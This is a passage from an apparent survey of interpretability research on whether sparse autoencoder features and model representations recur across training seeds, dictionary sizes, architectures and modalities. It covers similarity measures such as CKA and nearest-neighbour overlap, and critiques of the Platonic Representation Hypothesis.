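An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several ways to describe something real. Suppose part of the activation space has three dimensions. One SAE could describe it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share nothing. Yet both sets span exactly the same space. (The example is simplified, because SAEs cannot use negative weights, which rules out some alternatives.)

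Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They trained a simple classifier to identify one SAE's unstable features by their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. The main dimensions spanned by the unstable features in one run also fitted the unstable features in another run nearly as well.

The shared region of the unstable features spans an effective 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features. A random subspace as large as the shared region would contain about three fifths of the squared length of a typical vector, so the stronger evidence is that the fit was almost as good between runs as within one.

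To test whether crowding in a small subspace could make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these data recovered the other 80 features almost every time. The features in the plane had a reappearance score of about 0.25, although the plane was recognisable across runs. Crowding is therefore enough to make features unstable, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not show that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

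As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The choice of SAE affected this share more than the amount of training data did.

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
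| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Reproducibility is better seen as a necessary condition for finding a network's real features than as a sufficient one, so the most stable SAE isn't necessarily the closest to them. A method can be reproducible because it always chooses the same one of many equally good descriptions. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same answer each time on the same data, but the network may not use those directions as features. Gerasimov and colleagues show that the reproducibility of SAEs isn't purely a product of the method, because the stable share collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

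### Why other studies find fewer matches

Other studies report much lower figures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in the same order. In the small model Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

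Some of the missing features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted the feature's activity well. The closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

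*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the lowest match rates. When SAEs differed only in their random seed, only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features had a match.

| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Borobia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with and without pruning |
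| Activations | Residual stream | Output of a feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 16,384 | 32,768 | 9,216 to 18,432 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 million, used repeatedly |
| Matching rule | Nearest neighbour, decoder only | One-to-one, encoder and decoder must agree | Mutual nearest neighbour, decoder only |
| Matches at a cosine of 0.7 | About 75% on average | 42% | 1.1 to 3.9% |

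No study varies all these conditions together, so any explanation of the gap is partly inference. The choice between nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment explains little of the gap. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same result with either rule, and when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one assignment, the set of matched features hardly changed.

Dictionary size may explain some of the difference between the 75 and the 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and theirs was twice the size. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia 160M, and 57 per cent of the features at layer 7 were stable. Pairs of those SAEs must therefore have matched on at least 54 per cent of features on average, still above 42 per cent. Training time cannot explain the rest, because Paulo and Belrose trained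 for longer, which increases overlap. The more likely causes are that they also required the encoder vectors to match and took activations from a different place in the network.

The very low figures in the pruning study probably reflect too little training. Its small dictionaries should have increased the overlap, but its SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues used more than 600 times as many. In the unpruned models, the pruning study's SAEs failed to capture 36 to 41 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with about 11 per cent for the TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

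Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide more direct evidence that the amount of data matters. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. For one type of SAE, the fraction of shared features was 2 per cent after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. After 5 million tokens, the SAE already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, which shows that two SAEs can perform about equally well at reconstruction with mostly different features.

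Ghosh and colleagues did not compare seeds. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds could agree even less.

Shared initial weights may also explain an odd result in the pruning study. Borobia and colleagues found that up to 84 per cent of features matched between an SAE trained on the original Gemma 3 and one trained on a lightly pruned version, but only 2.7 per cent matched between two SAEs trained on the original model with different seeds. They take this contrast as evidence that features survive pruning, though it would be strange if a network had far more in common with its pruned version than with itself. The comparisons with pruned models used seed 0 as the reference, so both SAEs may have started with the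 same weights, and many features may have stayed close to them.

The link between matching and activity fits this explanation. After one kind of pruning, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features matched, compared with 15 per cent of the most frequently active fifth. Training adjusts a rarely active feature less often, so it would stay closer to its starting point. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarer features were less likely to match across different seeds. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. DeepMind started all of them from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers.

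### Feature splitting

Features are also hard to match between dictionaries of different sizes. In a larger SAE, several narrower features may replace a broad one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. They call it *absorption* when the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of its instances. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word activates instead.

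If splitting continued without limit, there would be no correct dictionary size or final list of features. Smith's example, in which a large SAE might list three colours and three shapes as nine coloured shapes, is a case of splitting.

### A theorem about atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct list may exist despite all this variation. They start from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model's representation f(x) of a text x is exactly a sum of M fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of one feature. Their uniqueness theorem makes three assumptions:

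1. Every strength is zero or positive, and at most K of the M features are present in any one text.
2. No two different combinations of up to K features produce the same representation, or nearly the same one. (Formally, a sum of up to 2K of the directions, with any weights, cannot be much shorter than its list of weights.)
3. Every set of K features occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely enough that no smaller subspace, or finite collection of them, contains all the cases.

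Suppose another dictionary also meets the first two conditions, perhaps with different values of M and K, and reproduces every f(x) exactly. The theorem implies that it cannot use fewer than K features per text. If it has fewer than M features in total, it must sometimes use at least 2K for a single text. If it has the same M and K, it is the original dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the original dictionary's features *atomic*.

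The coloured shapes show why the third assumption matters. The short dictionary has six features and uses two for each object, while the long one has nine and uses one. Both dictionaries work if every object has one colour and one shape, always at full strength. The theorem does not apply then, because the strengths never vary and no object is both red and blue. If the strengths of "red" and "square" varied separately, the nine-feature dictionary would fail, because a single "red square" direction could not reproduce every red square.

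The theorem assumes a representation of this form and does not show that any real model has one. Peng and colleagues point out that, given how much SAEs vary, such a strong conclusion could even be evidence against the hypothesis.

Their explanation of the variation is a second theorem, the *recovery principle*. It concerns an SAE that has only m features, fewer than M, and only approximates the representations. The theorem guarantees that this SAE will find every atomic feature i whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

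pᵢ ≥ C × (the sum of the frequencies of all features after the m most common)

where C is a constant. A larger SAE leaves out fewer features, so the sum is smaller and the guarantee covers more of them. On this account, SAEs of different sizes agree on the common atomic features and differ in how they deal with the rest.

The theorem also requires that the SAE use the right number of features per text, that its error be within a constant factor of the best possible, and that each feature sometimes occur without each of the others. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features it covers is proportional only to the square root of m. SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated data recovered a much larger fraction of the features.

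### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two *embedding models*, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to find similar texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will also appear in every larger one. In SAEs with about 4,000 features, 73 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching features by their activity on texts instead of by direction gave 60 and 66 per cent, respectively.

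SAEs trained on different texts should also have features in common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the SAE directions matched across collections. For PCA directions, the match rate was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain all of the SAE matches.

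A third prediction is that a large enough SAE will contain both a broad feature and the narrower features it covers. An SAE with room for only one feature about pets will learn a general pet direction. With room for two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The general feature should therefore split and then reappear as the SAE grows.

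Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that begin with "a". The figures below show how often the best feature for "a" responded to words with each of four beginnings.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate features had taken over most of the words that start with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAE had both those narrow features and a general one for "a". At every level of three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and biological species), recovery was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

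The reversal is the most distinctive of these results, but the larger SAEs could also use more features per text. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use the same number, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few features per text. If so, it is a fault in how researchers set up SAEs rather than a sign that concepts can be divided indefinitely.

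The other two predictions are harder to refute. "Many" doesn't specify a number, and the guarantee is so weak that a much lower rate of matching would also have satisfied it. The figures still show that a substantial part of what an SAE finds does not depend on its size or its exact training texts. But both models are embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, where most work on language models takes place, as a natural next test.

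The theory is compatible with much of the evidence on seeds. In GPT-2, the more frequent features were the ones that reappeared, as expected from the recovery principle. The second assumption may fail for the unstable features. If twenty features lie in one plane, any three of their directions are linearly dependent, so different combinations can produce the same activation and the uniqueness theorem does not apply. This connection is an inference, but it would explain why some features remained unstable even with 10 billion tokens.

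Peng and colleagues recommend larger SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because Paulo and Belrose measure the fraction of features that two SAEs share, while the recovery principle concerns the number. For example, 42 per cent of 32,768 features is about 14,000, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000. The number of shared features can therefore rise while the fraction falls, although these figures come from different models and do not establish a trend. Larger dictionaries might contain more reproducible features, along with an even larger number that vary from run to run.

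### Retraining the network

Long before SAEs, researchers compared retrained networks by matching individual neurons. Cosine similarity doesn't work between networks with different coordinates, so the usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activity of a neuron in one with that of a neuron in the other.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and others matched neurons across image classifiers that had the same architecture but different starting weights. They used both one-to-one assignment and a rule that lets several neurons share a match. Only some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks. Some groups of neurons spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons in those groups did not match. Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same pattern among SAE features eleven years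 later.

The figure was lower for language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they were consistently active on the same inputs as neurons in the other models. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, such as responding to particular words or letters, or to a token's position in the text.

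This result shows that a description in terms of single neurons rarely carries over to a retrained language model. It is much weaker evidence about directions, because two models could represent sentiment in the same way, along directions that combine many neurons, without any pair of neurons matching.

SAEs make it possible to compare directions, but two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features. A comparison between networks therefore needs a baseline from retraining the SAE on a single network, with the same dictionary size, data and matching rule. Suppose the SAEs of two separately trained networks share 40 per cent of their features. If two SAEs trained on just one of the networks share only 42 per cent, the method could hardly have given a higher figure, and the networks may be very similar despite the low overlap.

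### Changing the architecture

Some features recur even across very different architectures. In 2023, Amil Dravid and others reported finding neurons in both image classifiers and image generators that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. They named these "Rosetta neurons".

In *Towards Universality* (2025), Junxuan Wang and others compared two kinds of language model, a transformer and Mamba, which has no attention heads and passes information along the text in a running state. They trained SAEs on both models, matched the features by their activity, and reported that most features were similar in the two. They also compared the circuits that continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" when the full name has appeared earlier. The circuits had a similar structure, but Mamba stored information about each token one position later than the token itself.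 A single description of the circuit therefore applies to both models only if it leaves out this detail.

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison between their two embedding models, which come from different developers and produce vectors of different lengths. Each SAE had 131,072 features. About 11,000 feature pairs, or 8 per cent of each dictionary, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21 per cent, had a correlation of at least 0.5. It is hard to say whether 8 per cent is low without a baseline from two SAEs of this size on one model.

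The matched features include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and protectionism, trigonometric half-angle identities, and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant. These are much narrower than "positive sentiment", so two independently developed models can share fairly specific features.

Olah and colleagues' warning about correlated detectors also applies here. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, a feature for milkvetch and one for a wider group of wild legumes would be highly correlated if nearly all the legumes mentioned in the texts were milkvetches. Texts about other legumes would distinguish the two features, so the precision of a match depends on the texts used to test it.

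## Comparing whole representations across models

Researchers can also compare two models without matching any of their features. They give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other, as Laakso and Cottrell did with colour samples. The models can differ in architecture and width. The inputs can even be paired rather than identical, such as photographs for one model and their captions for the other.

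### Similarity tables and nearest neighbours

A widely used measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, researchers subtract the average activation from every activation, then compute the dot product of every pair of activations, including each activation with itself. The results form a table, K for the first model and L for the second. In its simplest form, CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

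CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every cell.

Suppose a model with one neuron represents a dog as 1, a wolf as 1 and a car as −2. A model with two neurons represents them as (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Each neuron's average over the three inputs is already zero, so the dot products are as follows.

| Pair | First model (K) | Second model (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog | 1 | 2 |
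| Wolf and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Car and car | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | −2 | −2 |
| Wolf and car | −2 | −2 |

Each pair of different items fills two cells, so it counts twice. The CKA is 36/√(36 × 40), or about 0.95. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the first model does not distinguish dogs from wolves at all. The large difference between the animals and the car dominates the score.

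Like Laakso and Cottrell's score, CKA stays the same under rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but not under a shear.

The other common measure uses *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs whose activations are closest to its own in each model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all inputs. If a dog's two nearest neighbours are a wolf and a fox in one model and a wolf and a cat in the other, the overlap for the dog is 50 per cent. The score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so the distances to them can differ between models.

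But an overlap of 50 per cent may be no better than chance. If each list has two neighbours and there are only four other items, each neighbour on the first list has a 2 in 4 chance of being on a random second list, so unrelated models would also overlap by 50 per cent on average. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 other items, chance overlap is only 1 per cent. In general, it is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items.

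### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early work on similarity between networks mostly concerned vision. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a group in Phillip Isola's laboratory began to look beyond vision in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. This work led to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which treats images and text as different views of one world and conjectures that models trained on either will converge on a shared statistical model of that world. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things.

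Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those in the vision models. They offered several explanations. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Another is that larger models are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks.

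### Which similarities survive calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance.

The first is width. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random activations are nearly at right angles. Both models' tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For two sets of random d-dimensional activations on n inputs, CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 when d is 256 and 0.8 when d is 4,096.

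Second, deeper models give more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs of layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a *permutation calibration*:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, with the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again.
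3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their tests on artificial data) and find the threshold c that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if the score is below c.

Shuffling preserves each model's geometry and breaks only the link between the models, so the threshold reflects their widths and depths. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

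They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs, as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score tracked the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well the activations match after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
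| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs, and it showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the *Aristotelian* hypothesis.

The correction weakens the original case less than the table might suggest. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the overlap between neighbours, which survives the correction. They had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out. A calibrated correlation of 0.45 is also still above zero, and Gröger and colleagues claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence, not to have ruled it out.

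### Structure without exact distances

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour comparisons cover only small neighbourhoods and ignore distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these differences explains why nearest-neighbour comparisons show agreement between models when CKA does not.

They chose the *minimum spanning tree* because they needed a measure that ignores distances but covers all the inputs. This is the set of links that joins the inputs into one network with the smallest total length. For 1,024 inputs, it has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share, which would be about 0.2 per cent by chance.

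After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both neighbours and trees, and both scores tended to rise with model size. You et al. conclude that the models' structures converge beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This overlap may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across model pairs. The tree score is therefore weaker evidence of global agreement than a score unrelated to neighbours would be.

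You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. They rescaled each model's distances to a common standard and gave every shared link the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models and t is the tolerance. A small t penalises even slight disagreement.

| Tolerance t | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
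|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test inevitably lowers scores, but the rise in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. Whether a measure uses distances therefore matters more than whether it is local or global. The exception is the strictest setting (t = 0.0001), where 89.7 per cent of pairs still had above-chance neighbour scores but only 40.2 per cent had above-chance tree scores.

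The models' disagreement about distance is moderate. The percentages in the table are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by somewhat less than a fifth on average. But this may be only weak evidence that the models are alike, because distances between neighbours in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

Bangachev and colleagues propose a reason why neighbours would agree and distances would not. Their model refines the linear representation hypothesis:

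activation = z₁m₁W₁ + z₂m₂W₂ + … + noise

Here each z is 1 if the input has a certain attribute and 0 otherwise, each m is how strongly the model expresses that attribute, and each W is the attribute's direction. Only the z values are the same in every model.

For example, suppose a dog has the attributes "animal", "furry", "four-legged" and "pet". A cat shares all four, a crocodile shares two and a lorry shares none. If the directions are at right angles and every strength is 1, the dot product with the dog is 4 for the cat and 2 for the crocodile. In a model that expresses "furry" with strength 1.5, the cat's dot product rises to 5.25 and the crocodile's stays at 2. The cat is still closest, but the distances have changed. Bangachev and colleagues prove that, when noise is low and the directions are nearly at right angles, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs are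 neighbours.

To test this, they took 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models and trained an SAE on each. Neighbours usually agreed more when computed from SAE features than from the original activations, especially between models of different modalities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of the same modality. In another test, they embedded common English words and found that text models' representations were more similar for frequent words than for rare ones. They attribute this to noise, since a model is trained on fewer examples of a rare word.

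These results fit their model but don't show that it is the only explanation. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, and SAEs have other problems, such as learning different features from different seeds. Still, all three studies support the same description in terms of neighbours, and none finds close agreement on distances.

### Universal dimensions in vision models

A single similarity score does not show which parts of a representation two models share. Two studies of vision models separate the shared parts from the rest and compare both with brains.

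Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, used PCA to split each network's activations into directions. They gave each direction a universality score, based on how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict it. A second score measured how well functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from eight people viewing the same 872 photographs could predict the direction.

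They did this for over 200,000 directions in three groups of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random seed, 19 with different architectures and 9 trained on different tasks. In every group, most directions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number were nearly universal, and these also matched the brain best. Networks with random weights had universal directions too, but those matched the brain much less closely and mainly captured simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness.

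Chen and Bonner then kept only the five or ten most universal directions in each trained network and compared the resulting table of dissimilarities with the brain's. The similarity scores did not fall, and on average rose slightly. So a whole network's similarity to the brain can depend on a handful of directions and provide almost no information about the thousands of others.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they built a table of similarities between the photographs and broke it down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or positive. One dimension, for example, might give high numbers to animals and low numbers to furniture. They matched dimensions one to one between models and scored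 each by how consistently it reappeared, correcting for chance.

The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on one model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension scored well below the practical maximum. People who looked at the top photographs for a sample of dimensions found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as food or animals.

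| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an object-recognition area, of two macaques | Models with more universal dimensions predicted activity better (r = 0.74) |
| People's choices of the odd one out among three objects | Models with more universal dimensions predicted choices better (r = 0.76) |
| The same choices, using only half of each model's dimensions | 42% correct with the universal half, 37% with the model-specific half, 33% by chance |

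The universal half of the dimensions also did better than the model-specific half in the cortex test. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that had received further training to match human similarity judgements and found that universality had risen in eight.

Universality had almost no correlation with a model's size (0.08) or its accuracy at naming objects (−0.04). This seems to conflict with the claim that larger and better models converge, although Huh and colleagues used a different measure and every model here processes images. On average, removing a universal dimension changed a model's similarity table no more than removing a model-specific one. A description that uses only universal dimensions can therefore be easy to understand and still omit much of how a model arranges its inputs.

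### Shared data or a shared world

Models might converge because they all learn from human data. People choose what to photograph, write the captions and design the architectures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim that different models share a structure from the claim that the structure is accurate about the world, and notes that plenty of writing records no observations of the world. Simon and colleagues see a benefit in this, because if a network's structure mainly reflects its data, studying language models may teach us something about the people who wrote the text.

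Huh and colleagues suggested that the similarity of two items may converge on a property of the data, their *pointwise mutual information*. This is the logarithm of how many times more often the items occur together than expected by chance. If 10 per cent of photographs contain a dog, 5 per cent a leash and 4 per cent both, dogs and leashes occur together eight times more often than they would by chance. A collection of wildlife photographs would give a very different number. Bangachev and colleagues object that these quantities may differ between datasets and between images and text, so it is unclear why models trained on different data would converge.

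Architecture may also matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that shared architecture accounts for much of the similarity and that training pushes models apart. But random weights can preserve some of the similarity in the inputs, and training may replace this with a different kind of similarity. Chen and Bonner's findings support that reading, since the universal directions they found in untrained networks mostly tracked brightness, while those in trained networks grouped images by meaning.

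The best reply to the shared-data objection is that the dimensions vision models share are also the ones that best predict activity in the cortex of macaques, which have never trained on captioned images from the internet. *Representing Beauty* (2025) uses this evidence to argue that common datasets or architectures cannot fully explain what models share. In a preliminary test, Chen and Bonner also found shared directions among networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places. But Mahner and colleagues found that a network trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, about half that of similar networks trained on varied objects.

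This reply works against the narrow objection that models are alike only because they were trained on the same files. It is less effective against the broader view of Bosch and colleagues that similar representations reflect similar conditions of development. The present evidence fits that view, because macaques and humans are related and have similar eyes, and the experiments used photographs of scenes and objects that people find worth photographing.

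### Similarity and content

Even perfect agreement between two models would not show what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues this using Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. Correlation can't distinguish these two interpretations, and finding a second model with the same pattern doesn't help, because that model also responds to horses in poor light.

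Landau and Keren think the solution is to ask what a state is for. In *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and evolution usually supplies the function. Artificial systems did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well, so states in a trained network could also have them. Researchers would then have to find out how later parts of the network use the state and how that use contributes to success at a task.

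Landau and Keren treat the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem, but chance similarity is a different problem. It shrinks as researchers add inputs, and shuffling can remove it, whereas the disjunction problem remains however strong and genuine the similarity is. The disjunction problem is mainly an objection to the claim that models represent reality itself. Landau and Keren acknowledge that the more modest claim, that models converge on similar statistical structure, does not depend on solving it.

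### How fine the agreement is

The "local" neighbourhoods in these studies are fairly broad. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

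| Items to search | Neighbours listed | Neighbours as a share of all items | Overlap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% | 0.135 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 |

Even in the small collection, an overlap of 0.135 means that the models shared only one or two neighbours out of ten. In the large one, they shared fewer than one in a hundred. This is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would match at every level of detail. In a collection with more cars, the nearest neighbour might reasonably be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

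*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues would accept much of this, since the overlap remained stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. But having closer neighbours does not have to reduce agreement. Pairs of models of the same modality continued to agree when the collection grew in the same way. The drop therefore shows that vision and language models differ at fine grain. Richer captions and stronger language models did not remove it, and with a million items, better language models showed a much weaker tendency to agree more with DINOv2.

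For a vision model and a language model, these measures support descriptions about as detailed as "this input lies among the cars", but not "its closest neighbour is the same car seen from the same angle". Two vision models can share descriptions of the more detailed kind. Both kinds describe how whole inputs are arranged, and neither identifies the direction that carries a particular feature or shows that the model uses it.

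## Experiments that carry a description from one model to another

A transfer experiment takes a direction from one model, translates it into a second model's activation space and adds it to the activations there. If the second model's output then changes as expected, the translated direction corresponds to something the second model uses.

### Held-out concepts and controls

The *source* is the model that supplies the direction, and the *receiver* is the model that researchers steer with it. The experiment has three steps:

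1. Record a vector for each of many words in both models, and fit an *alignment map* that takes each source vector as close as possible to the receiver's vector for the same word.
2. Use the map to translate the vector for a concept that played no part in the fitting.
3. Add the translated vector to the receiver's activations and look at the output.

Suppose the source model has "cat" at (2, 1) and "lorry" at (−1, 1), while the receiver has them at (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). A quarter turn counterclockwise takes each source vector exactly to its counterpart. It also takes the source's "dog" vector, (2, 0), to (0, 2). If the receiver's own "dog" vector is (0.2, 2.1), the translation is about 5 degrees off, even though the map was fitted without that word.

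The concept has to be held out when fitting the map because a flexible map can memorise the data it is fitted to. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so an unrestricted linear map could normally take Llama's vectors for 1,000 words to the receiver's vectors for 1,000 unrelated words without error. A rotation has less freedom, but it can still partly fit random pairs. Murphy and Brostow fitted one to randomly re-paired words, and it scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.77 for the correct pairs.

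Researchers also need a random direction as a control, because a strong push in any direction can disrupt a model and make a behaviour rarer for reasons unrelated to the concept. Another control is a shuffled map, which researchers fit in the usual way but to wrongly paired words. Its translations still land in the part of the receiver's space where word vectors lie, so if they work as well as those from the correctly paired map, the correct pairing contributed nothing.

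### The Jacobian lens

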